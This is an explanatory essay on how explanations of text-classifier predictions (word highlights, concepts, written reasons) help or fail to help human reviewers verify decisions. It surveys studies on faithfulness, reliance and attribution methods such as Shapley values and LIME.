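# Word highlights or semantic explanations: which help people verify a model's decisions

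## Highlighted words and explanations in terms of meaning

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set, such as toxic or acceptable, fraudulent or legitimate, true or false. Developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its output mostly matches the labels. Nobody writes the rules down, so a person who wants to know why the classifier labelled a particular email fraudulent has no rule to look up and needs an explanation of that one prediction. Researchers call this a local explanation. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour across a whole body of texts.

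A reviewer decides whether to accept a single prediction. Verification means finding out whether the prediction, or the reason given with it, is correct. A classifier can label an email correctly for a bad reason, and a reviewer who checks only the label will miss this. Explanations for reviewers fall into two broad kinds. Word highlights mark single words to show how much each one moved the model's output (the technical literature also calls them saliency or token attribution). Semantic explanations use units of meaning larger than a word, such as phrases, named concepts, labelled passages or sentences.

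### Why someone has to check

Content moderation is the obvious case. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review and that its share would grow by the end of the year. By November, Meta employees had complained to the *Guardian* that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly took down posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, since a system that makes fewer mistakes than people still makes some, and each appeal concerns a single post rather than the system's average performance.

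Fraud detection has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. It was 92.3 percent accurate on 967 test emails, labelling 30 fraudulent ones legitimate and 44 legitimate ones fraudulent. The accuracy figure doesn't show which 74 emails it got wrong.

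In fact-checking, the tools have been weaker and the users more sceptical. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) cites an evaluation in which professional journalists judged that one automated tool classified only 59 percent of claims correctly and that only 58 percent of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. The ten fact-checking professionals whom Warren and colleagues interviewed needed explanations that show how the model reached its verdict, refer to specific evidence and flag what is uncertain or missing, none of which a label alone provides.

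### One email, five explanations

Take a short email, made up for the purpose:

> Subject: Mailbox notice
>
> Your mailbox closes at 6 pm today. To keep your messages, open the attached form and confirm your password.
>
> IT Service Desk

A classifier labels it fraudulent. The reviewer could see any of the following explanations next to that label. They are invented too, but each follows a format that researchers have built.

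| Form | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Colour on "closes", "today", "attached" and "password", darkest on "password" |
| Highlighted phrases | Colour on "closes at 6 pm today" and "confirm your password" |
| Labelled passages | "IT Service Desk": claimed identity. "open the attached form and confirm your password": call to action |
| Named concepts | Detected: problem alert, time pressure, attachment interaction. Not detected: update notification, operational tone, reply request |
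| Sentence of reasons | "The message threatens to close an account within hours and asks for a password, which a real IT department would not request this way." |

**Highlighted words** are the simplest of these to define. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), the explanation is a list of numbers (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*ᵢ estimates how important token *i* was to the prediction. One way to get the numbers is to delete each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. The display shows the numbers as shades of colour. Unlike the label alone, the highlights show the reviewer where in the email the evidence is, but the reviewer has to work out everything else. For example, "attached" is common in office email. It presumably matters here because it is next to "password", but the highlighting doesn't show this.

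Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates the gap with a fact-checking example, a claim about the Rodney King riots and the most populous county in the USA. The top single words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". These are all relevant, but they don't show that the verdict is supported by the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence.

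Highlighting phrases partly solves this problem. Sun describes a version that scores pairs of phrases, so that "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim appears linked to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. The reviewer no longer has to guess which words belong together, but still has to know that Los Angeles County is the most populous one or, in the email, that scammers often use a deadline a few hours away to hurry a victim.

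**Labelled passages** are highlights that also state the role each stretch of text plays. *PiMRef* (2025), a system for detecting phishing (emails that impersonate someone in order to steal information), highlights the sender's claimed identity and any calls to action. The reviewer can then check something specific, such as whether the email really came from the IT service desk. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, gives every marked passage a type, "AI" or "human", and a short reason, so one document can show evidence for both answers. The role labels are themselves judgements, and the reviewer has to decide whether each one fits its passage. The labels alone also don't show how much each passage counted towards the model's decision.

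An explanation can also use **named concepts**, which are properties that a person can recognise in the input, instead of pointing to its wording. The six in the table come from Bogani and colleagues, who displayed them as boxes below the email, blue for detected and grey for not detected, and gave participants a definition of each. For instance, an email shows time pressure if it "emphasises immediacy, deadlines, or the need for rapid action". Their classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which first detects the concepts and then computes its label from them alone. Unlike a highlight, a list of concepts can show that something is absent. The email does not invite a reply, for example, and that also bears on the label.

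The list does not show where in the email a concept occurs, or whether the detector was right. The detector found about 7 percent of the 67 test emails that the dataset marks as asking the recipient to open an attachment, so it could easily have left the attachment box grey for the email above. The concept scores may also carry information that their names do not describe, a subtler problem called concept leakage.

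A **sentence of reasons** helps the reader most. It connects the threat to the request and adds a fact from outside the email about how real IT departments behave. But we don't know whether the classifier used any of it. A sentence can also explain almost nothing. "This is an obvious phishing attempt" is an example of label leakage, because it reveals the model's answer without explaining how the model reached it.

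Explanations lower in the table leave the reviewer less to interpret but contain more claims that could be false.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers often conflate these two qualities, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for defining and testing them separately.

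The sentence about the IT department could be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the classifier reacted only to the missing greeting, because most of the fraudulent emails in its training data lacked one. If a separate program, trained on reasons people had written for similar emails, produced the sentence, it could make sense throughout without describing any of the classifier's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg specifically note that a text generator trained on human explanations has no guarantee of faithfulness. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a judge is weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

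Highlighted words can also be faithful to the model but confusing to people. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained simple classifiers on 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews of Chicago hotels. "Chicago" was one of the words that most reliably pushed a review towards "deceptive". Highlighting it is about as faithful as an explanation gets, since this type of classifier just adds up a weight for each word, and the weight on "Chicago" can be read directly. Yet in a lab study, all eight participants reported confusion when they saw only the highlighted words, and several made up reasons that had no basis in the model.

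The word is probably predictive because people who invent a hotel stay tend to write out the hotel's full name, including the city. Qu and colleagues got this explanation by asking language models what pattern might lie behind the predictive words, and participants found the highlights easier to reason about with the pattern beside them. However, the classifier only has a weight for the word and doesn't represent the habit of writing out full names. Qu and colleagues therefore treat the patterns as hypotheses about why words are predictive in the data, not as faithful accounts of the model.

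Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a reviewer cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They add that better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the classifier's reasoning. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because it has to simplify, and would rather measure faithfulness by degree.

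Studies therefore need to measure separately whether people like an explanation, understand it and catch errors with it. Ratings measure liking. A common test of understanding is forward simulation, in which people use explanations to predict the model's output. Error detection is the share of wrong predictions that reviewers reject, and its reverse, over-reliance, is accepting the model's prediction when it is wrong. To attribute any improvement to the explanation, a study also needs a label-only condition, in which people see the prediction without an explanation, because the label alone changes what people decide.

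### Two opposing expectations

Word highlights should arguably be easier to check than explanations in terms of meaning because they sit on the text itself. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared highlights with written reasons for fake-review detection. They noted that a reader can take in highlights at a glance but has to match each written reason, shown in a separate panel, back to the review. Highlights also add no new terms for readers to interpret. Readers can disagree about whether an email shows an "operational tone" in a way they can't about whether it contains the word "password". When two of the researchers in Bogani and colleagues' team independently marked which concepts were present in their study emails, they agreed 74 percent of the time before discussing the differences.

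This argument assumes that people read highlights correctly, which is doubtful. In the experiments in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), readers misjudged words' importance scores even though the colour showed them directly. Their judgements shifted with the length of the word and of the sentence, and with the highlighting elsewhere in the sentence.

The opposite expectation starts from how people judge texts. The ten people whom Naveed and colleagues interviewed about fake reviews talked about length, contradictions, a balance of good and bad points, and a tone that pushed the product. Few of these cues can be found in a single word. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue that people often reason with concepts and that explanations should match this. They describe an experiment in which 50 people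 had to work out whether an image classifier relied on the picture or on a caption printed beneath it. With highlighted pixels, 52 percent got it right, about what guessing would give, whereas participants were almost always right when they saw scores for named concepts. The difference is large, but the experiment used images, and participants were choosing between two possible causes, a task that suits concept scores unusually well. For text, Toker and colleagues add that concepts condense a long document into something a person can take in.

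An explanation in the reviewer's own terms may also be easier to believe when the model is wrong. The harmless emails in *PiMRef*'s user study were genuine account-security notices, chosen because their urgent tone resembles phishing. Suppose a classifier labels one of them fraudulent and lists the concepts "problem alert" and "time pressure". A reviewer who checks the text will find both concepts there and may accept the wrong label. Highlights on "security" and "immediately" might work better if they led the reviewer to read the surrounding sentence and notice that the email never asks for a password. They might also work worse, because two alarming words in red look like evidence, while a concept explanation with a grey box for "attachment interaction" would at least have shown that one usual sign of fraud was missing.

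## Deciding what the reviewer has to verify

Accepting a label together with its explanation means accepting more than the label. When a reviewer sees "fraudulent" above an email with "confirm your password" in red, the screen presents four separate claims:

- the label is right
- the cited evidence is present in the text
- the model used that evidence
- the evidence is a good reason for the label

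In the earlier example of the mailbox notice from the IT service desk, the reviewer can see that the red phrase is in the email, which settles one of the four. To find out whether the phrase affected the classifier's decision, the reviewer would have to delete it and run the classifier again. Judging whether a request for a password is a good reason to suspect fraud requires knowledge of scams and IT departments. Whether the email is fraudulent depends on who sent it, which the reviewer could establish by phoning the service desk but not from the highlighting.

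Suppose the service desk sends a genuine notice that reads "We will never ask you to confirm your password", and the classifier labels it fraudulent because of the last three words. The classifier did use those words, but the label is wrong because they are part of a warning. A reviewer who checks only that the highlighted words are in the email and sound like fraud will miss the mistake.

The five forms of explanation make different claims easy to check:

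| Form | Evidence is present | Model used it | Good reason for the label | Label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Visible at once | Implied, not visible | Reviewer has to supply the reason | Reviewer has to judge from the email |
| Highlighted phrases | Visible at once | Implied, not visible | Slightly easier, since related words stay together | Reviewer has to judge from the email |
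| Labelled passages | Visible, but the role needs judging | Implied, not visible | The role suggests why the passage matters | Easier if the role points to something checkable, such as a claimed sender |
| Named concepts | Reviewer has to search the email | Built into a concept bottleneck model, apart from concept leakage | Open to judgement: does time pressure suggest fraud? | Reviewer has to judge from the email |
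| Sentence of reasons | Only if it quotes or paraphrases the email | Implied, not visible | Stated in full | Easier if it adds a fact that the reviewer can look up |

### Explanations as a way of checking the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that someone deciding a single case needs the answer to be right, so an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this. An explanation that misdescribes the model's reasoning is good enough if the reader can use it to check the answer, while a perfectly faithful one, such as all the weights of a large linear model, may be useless for checking.

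Their standard of success is complementary performance, which means the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains why the standard is so demanding. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and people are right 60 percent, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no useful information.

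Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computing, which is a proposed solution that makes an answer quick to check. Suppose you have to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The time needed to find a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but you can check a finished one by looking at each link once. Similarly, if an AI reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path, a person can check whether it crosses a wall without searching the maze.

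This advantage is easy to lose. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route is bad, but there may be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a path to the recommended exit won't help much, because the person also needs the shortest paths to the other two.

Classifying a text is often more like choosing between the three exits. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly labels a film review positive. Highlights can pick out real praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, which a person will discover only by reading the rest. Fok and Weld contrast this with the question of where Albert Einstein was born, where a highlighted span from a trusted source giving his birthplace as Ulm is conclusive. Both explanations are highlighted text, but finding the span about Einstein in the source confirms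 the answer, whereas some praise in a review is compatible with either label.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the maze case with a simulated AI that picked the right exit 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in large ones, on a 50 by 50 grid. The researchers then wrote the same path as directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. With the directions, people over-relied more than with the highlighted path and about as much as with no explanation. In a follow-up with 15 people, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong exit.

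Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking a model's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of just accepting it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI suggestions, which helped when they made checking easy, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. By this reasoning, an explanation helps a reviewer of a forty-page document more than a reviewer of a four-line email, who can just read it.

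### The studies behind the theory

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 comparisons from 25 papers. For each one they recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance. Grouped by type of explanation, the results are:

| Explanation | Comparisons | Enabled verification | Team beat both human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, including five comparisons with highlighted text | 18 | 0 | 0, plus 1 unclear |
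| Maps of important image regions, one of them combined with prototypes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar example images | 1 | 0 | 0, plus 1 unclear |
| Written rationales | 5 | 2 | 2, plus 1 unclear |
| Interactive rationales | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Highlighted maze path | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the three unclear cases, the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone, but it also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the gain can't be attributed to the explanation. Two of the three cases come from Bansal and colleagues. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed one of them, on law-school admission questions, and found that participants did only slightly better than a rational baseline.

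The rest of the table fits the theory. All five comparisons in which people could verify the answer produced complementary performance, and no others clearly did. But Fok and Weld themselves judged whether people could verify the answer, and they did so for studies whose results were already known. At least one of the five successes is also weaker than its tick suggests.

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked people to accept or reject answers from a question-answering system, using questions on which it was right half the time. People who heard only the answer judged 57.2 percent of cases correctly. Adding the system's confidence raised this to 68.1 percent, and adding a sentence of evidence from Wikipedia as well raised it to 75.6 percent. People who read a longer passage on a screen reached 77.6 percent.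 This is good evidence that retrieved text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody answered the questions without the system, so the study cannot show that people did better with it than they would have alone. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may also not know the right one.

Even here the evidence sometimes misled people. In 60 to 65 percent of the errors that González and colleagues analysed, the passage was plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but the source passage it cited described him only as a Portuguese priest and friar.

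Explanations also helped people in Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), *What can AI do for me?*. The table lists these explanations as "rationale", but the trivia players saw highlighted words in the question, passages retrieved from earlier material, and a list of scored guesses. Highlights helped experts most, while the retrieved passages helped novices most. So word highlights can help people who know enough to use them, at least when the task allows some checking.

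González and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that their evidence worked when sentiment highlights had not because it told people something new. Highlights on a product review mark words the reader can already see. A reviewer of emails or comments is usually in the same position.

### Two meanings of appropriate reliance

Many researchers aim for appropriate reliance rather than complementary performance. Appropriate reliance describes how the person treats the AI's advice, and Fok and Weld distinguish two versions of it.

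**Outcome-graded reliance** is appropriate when the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) are both failures by this standard. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known. They imagine two loan applications that are identical on paper and get the same prediction from the AI. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two cases apart beforehand.

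**Strategy-graded reliance** is appropriate when the person accepts the AI's advice if the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. For example, someone who is right 60 percent of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time, and deferring is still sensible in the rare case where the AI turns out to be wrong.

Fok and Weld also show that people can do well on outcome-graded reliance and still get poor results. In their example, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. Their AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. They accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves, so Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent. Both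 rely on the AI almost perfectly by the outcome standard. This gap between reliance and accuracy disappears when there are only two labels, because a moderator who knows that "toxic" is wrong knows that the answer is "acceptable".

Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard, but a reviewer who meets it may catch no errors. If a classifier is more accurate than its reviewer, and nothing about the individual case shows when the classifier is likely to be wrong, the reviewer should accept every label. An organisation that employs people to catch errors therefore still needs to look at outcomes.

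A single outcome score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75 percent of trials, so accepting all of it would have scored 75 percent for appropriate reliance, graded by outcome. Participants' scores rose from 61.8 percent with the overall advice alone to 66.9 percent when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. They had become more willing to follow the AI but were no better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, likewise argues that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests are merely complying with it.

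### Objections and later tests

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute that verifiability is what makes explanations useful. They start with a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows how texts, predictions and true labels are statistically related. Let *R* be the best average score this person can achieve with the information in brackets. If a method computes the explanation *Z* from the text *X* and the prediction *Ŷ* alone, then

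*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

because *Z* contains nothing that the person couldn't have worked out from the other two. So an explanation can only help people who would otherwise fail to use everything in the text. Letting them verify the answer is one way to do that, but an explanation might also help by prompting them to use what they already know.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A perfectly rational person wouldn't need the path through the maze either. The path helps because real people find it hard to search a large maze. The equation also doesn't cover the Einstein example, where the evidence comes from a source the person hadn't seen.

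Guo and colleagues also re-analysed two experiments that Fok and Weld's table lists as not enabling verification. For sentiment, explanations changed accuracy by between minus 2 and plus 1 percentage points. For deceptive hotel reviews, word highlights raised accuracy by 10 points, apparently without enabling verification, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of the gain may therefore have come from something other than which words were marked, such as a greater willingness to follow the model.

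A more direct test supports the theory. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an AI-written justification. Overall accuracy was similar, at 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 percent respectively, but the justification group accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, compared with 71.5 percent for the full-article group and 64.7 percent for the paragraph group. These averages imply that people with justifications rejected only about 40 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 74 percent for those with the full article and 81 percent for those with paragraphs. The paragraphs gave people something to check the answer against, and cut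 the average time per correct judgement from 46 seconds to 33.

Explanations don't always help people verify an answer, even when the answer can be checked. Fok and Weld give mathematics as an example of a subject where people can demonstrate that an answer is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge AI answers to competition-style math problems. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the AI's justification. The study is small, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped the students, who could already judge most answers without them.

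Other tasks may have no demonstrably right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues give toxicity as an example and say they don't know whether their findings would carry over. If the theory requires a correct answer to verify, it offers little help to a moderator deciding whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. But the moderator can still check whether the comment contains a threat and whether the platform's policy treats threats as toxic. These are checks on whether the evidence is present and whether it is a good reason, and an explanation that names the threat could help with both.

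Fok and Weld explicitly exclude debugging and auditing, which aim to find out how a model behaves in general. In those tasks, the most important claim to verify is that the model used the evidence, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation defeats the purpose. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations were and asked participants to state the rule that an AI used to separate two classes. Fourteen participants identified the rule when the explanations were 100 percent correct, 17 at 85 percent, 4 at 70 percent and 2 at 55 percent.

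## Checking a prediction from highlighted words

Researchers can compute the numbers behind word highlights in several ways, and one method can show a word pushing the classifier towards its label while another shows the same word pushing it away. The conclusions a reviewer can draw from a dark shade therefore depend on the method that produced it.

### How a word gets its score

The most direct method is to delete each word in turn. *AISA* (2026), a highway-construction safety system that assigns injury codes to accident reports, scores each word by how much its deletion lowers a code's probability. The score is easy to understand, but it can miss repeated evidence. If an email asks for a password twice, deleting either request may change nothing, so both score near zero even though together they decided the label.

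Gradient methods don't delete anything. A neural network converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. As Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, point out, a gradient of zero doesn't mean that a word contributed nothing. A classifier that is already certain barely reacts to small changes in any word. Integrated Gradients, a refinement, starts from a neutral baseline input *x*′, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and adds up the gradients along the way. For one number *x*ᵢ in the input and a classifier *f*, the score is

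(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

and a token's score is the sum over all of its numbers. The developer has to choose the baseline, and a different baseline can give different highlights.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with copies that resemble the original counting more. The linear model's weight for each word determines that word's highlight.

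Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the classifier's score. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in a random order and noting how much the score changes when word *i* arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

*a*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

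The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, *v*(*S*) is the classifier's score when only the words in *S* are present, and *n* is the number of words. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. The values add up to the score for the full text minus the score for the empty text. A text of 20 words has about a million subsets, so programs such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimate the values.

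### The two words "not good"

An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these scores, where 1 is certainly positive and 0 certainly negative:

| Text | Positive score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

Shapley values average each word's effect on the score over the two possible orders. "Not" changes the score by −0.1 if it is added first (0.5 to 0.4) and by −0.8 if it is added after "good" (0.9 to 0.1), which averages to −0.45. "Good" changes it by +0.4 if it is added first and by −0.3 if it is added after "not", which averages to +0.05.

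Removing one word at a time uses fewer of the four scores. Without "not", the text is "good" and the score is 0.9 instead of 0.1, so "not" gets −0.8. Without "good", the text is "not" and the score is 0.4, so "good" gets −0.3.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Removing one word at a time | −0.80 | −0.30 | −1.10 |

If red means negative and green means positive, "good" is faintly green on one screen and clearly red on the other. Both calculations are correct, but one averages the word's effect over all the ways of building up the text, while the other measures the effect of deleting only that word from the finished text.

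Both Shapley and removal highlights hide the most important fact about this classifier, which is how it combines the two words. If the words acted independently, "not good" would score 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. It actually scores 0.1, so the combination changes the score by −0.7. The Shapley calculation splits this in half and adds −0.35 to each word's own effect. Removal scores include the full −0.7 for each word, which is why they add up to −1.10 although the text scores only 0.40 below the empty one. A reviewer can't recover this interaction from two coloured words. A simpler classifier that always subtracted 0.45 for "not" and added 0.05 for "good" would produce exactly the same Shapley highlights.

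In this example, LIME reproduces the Shapley values if it gives all four texts equal weight. If it gives the empty text almost no weight, because an empty text hardly resembles "not good", it reproduces the removal scores. The colour of "good" therefore depends on a setting that the reviewer never sees.

Highlighting methods also disagree on real texts. Lu and colleagues applied seven methods to one classifier's predictions on 100 film reviews and compared the 40 words that each method ranked highest. Two closely related gradient methods shared 87 percent of their words, but LIME shared less than 30 percent with any of the other six. Someone checking the classifier's label for a film review could therefore see largely different highlights depending on the method used.

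### What the reviewer has to add

Most readers combine "not" and "good" without noticing, because they know how negation works, but other highlights are harder to combine. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, computed Integrated Gradients for an online comment that their classifier correctly labelled non-toxic with 99.7 percent probability. The highest-scoring tokens were "away", "war" and "to". The scores don't show whether these tokens affected the prediction jointly, and it is hard to see why "to" would make a comment harmless.

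After grouping the words, a reviewer has to guess why they matter. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tested how well people do this. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and picked out words that reliably predict one sentiment but look as if they should predict the opposite or none. "Problems" predicts a positive review because happy customers write "no more problems". "Fit" predicts a negative one because people mostly mention the fit of a car part when it doesn't fit.

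Three hundred people took part, 50 in each version of the interface. Those who saw only the word guessed its direction correctly half the time, no better than chance. Only a quarter got the direction right and also said that an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. With a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, more people got the direction right, but they struggled to describe situations in which someone would use the word that way, and they didn't find the chart especially understandable or trustworthy. The best results came from combining the chart with example reviews or typical phrases. The researchers deliberately chose puzzling words, so the chance-level result applies to the highlights that a reviewer most needs help with, not to words like "terrible" or "great".

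Someone checking the prediction who correctly guesses why the model relied on "fit" still has to make the hardest judgement, which is whether that reason applies to this review. Reviews that mention "fit" tend to be negative, but that is a bad reason to call "perfect fit, easy to install" negative. To find the mistake, the person has to work out the general pattern and then notice that this review breaks it. The word is highlighted the same way whether or not a review follows the pattern.

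### Misreading the colours

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* showed that people also misread the scores themselves. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues gave 50 people 150 short sentences from English reviews, coloured the words according to random scores, and asked how important one of the words was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. No shade of red has a correct rating, so the researchers looked for anything besides the shade that affected the ratings.

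Shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people did use the highlighting. But at the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually as participants worked through the 150 examples. Words with strong positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour.

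That last effect is the most worrying for a reviewer. It suggests that people partly answered the easier question of how important the word seemed to them. One participant rated a red full stop 3 out of 7, explaining that they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. If reviewers discount highlights that make no sense to them and inflate those that do, the model's reasoning will look more sensible than it was, and they may overlook the clearest sign that something is wrong.

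The effects of shade, word length, sentence length and practice also appeared when 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task. Word length still affected ratings in another study of 60 people that used real Integrated Gradients scores. Replacing the colours with a bar above each word removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted errors stopped the upward drift but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither fix removed most of the other distortions.

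In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences, such as "York" in a sentence about a company based in New York. When the scores were random, a darker "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, while a darker neighbour from outside the phrase made the rated word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but left and right neighbours had different effects. The study shows that such distortions exist in one common setting but provides little evidence of how large they would be elsewhere. Jacovi and colleagues nevertheless question whether developers should keep displaying scores word by word.

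Some of this misreading may help. A person who lets a darkly highlighted "not" influence their view of "good" is treating the two words as a unit, as the classifier did in the invented example, even though the word scores rate each word separately.

### Guessing the label from a few words

Lu and colleagues showed crowd workers only the words that a method had ranked highest, in their original positions, with dots replacing the rest of the text. The workers had to choose the label or answer "I don't know". The texts were film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and news items on four topics. Across two experiments, half of the 800 participants judged texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the other half judged texts that it had got wrong. Five people judged each display, and the most common answer counted.

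With five words visible, workers identified the true label of this percentage of texts:

| Method | Reviews, classifier right | News, classifier right | Reviews, classifier wrong | News, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 74 | 79 | 21 | 50 |
| Plain gradient | 75 | 65 | 33 | 29 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 73 | 15 | 24 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 56 | 12 | 22 |
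| DeepLIFT | 52 | 61 | 29 | 28 |
| Input × gradient | 46 | 61 | 28 | 26 |
| LIME | 30 | 33 | 14 | 18 |
| Random words | 25 | 46 | 19 | 15 |

(Attention scores are the weights with which the network combines information from different words. DeepLIFT and input × gradient are variants of the gradient method.)

When the classifier was right, people could often guess its label from five well-chosen words out of as many as 256 tokens. Integrated Gradients came out best overall, while LIME, DeepLIFT and input × gradient did not clearly beat random words on both datasets. LIME may still describe the classifier well. In earlier automated tests cited by Lu and colleagues, deleting LIME's top words reduced the classifier's confidence more than deleting those of any other method tested. If a classifier relies on odd words, a faithful method will highlight them, and people won't be able to guess the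 label. The crowd workers' answers measure how much sense the words make to people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Showing workers more words sometimes made their labelling worse. With Integrated Gradients, workers could label 28 of 100 film reviews from a few words but not from a larger number. They labelled one negative review correctly from its top five words, which included "problem", but failed when they saw 20 or more. Only five people judged each display, so some of these reversals are probably noise. Lu and colleagues think they happen because a single word can change the apparent meaning of a whole text, whereas someone who has recognised a cat in part of a picture will rarely stop recognising it when they see more of the picture.

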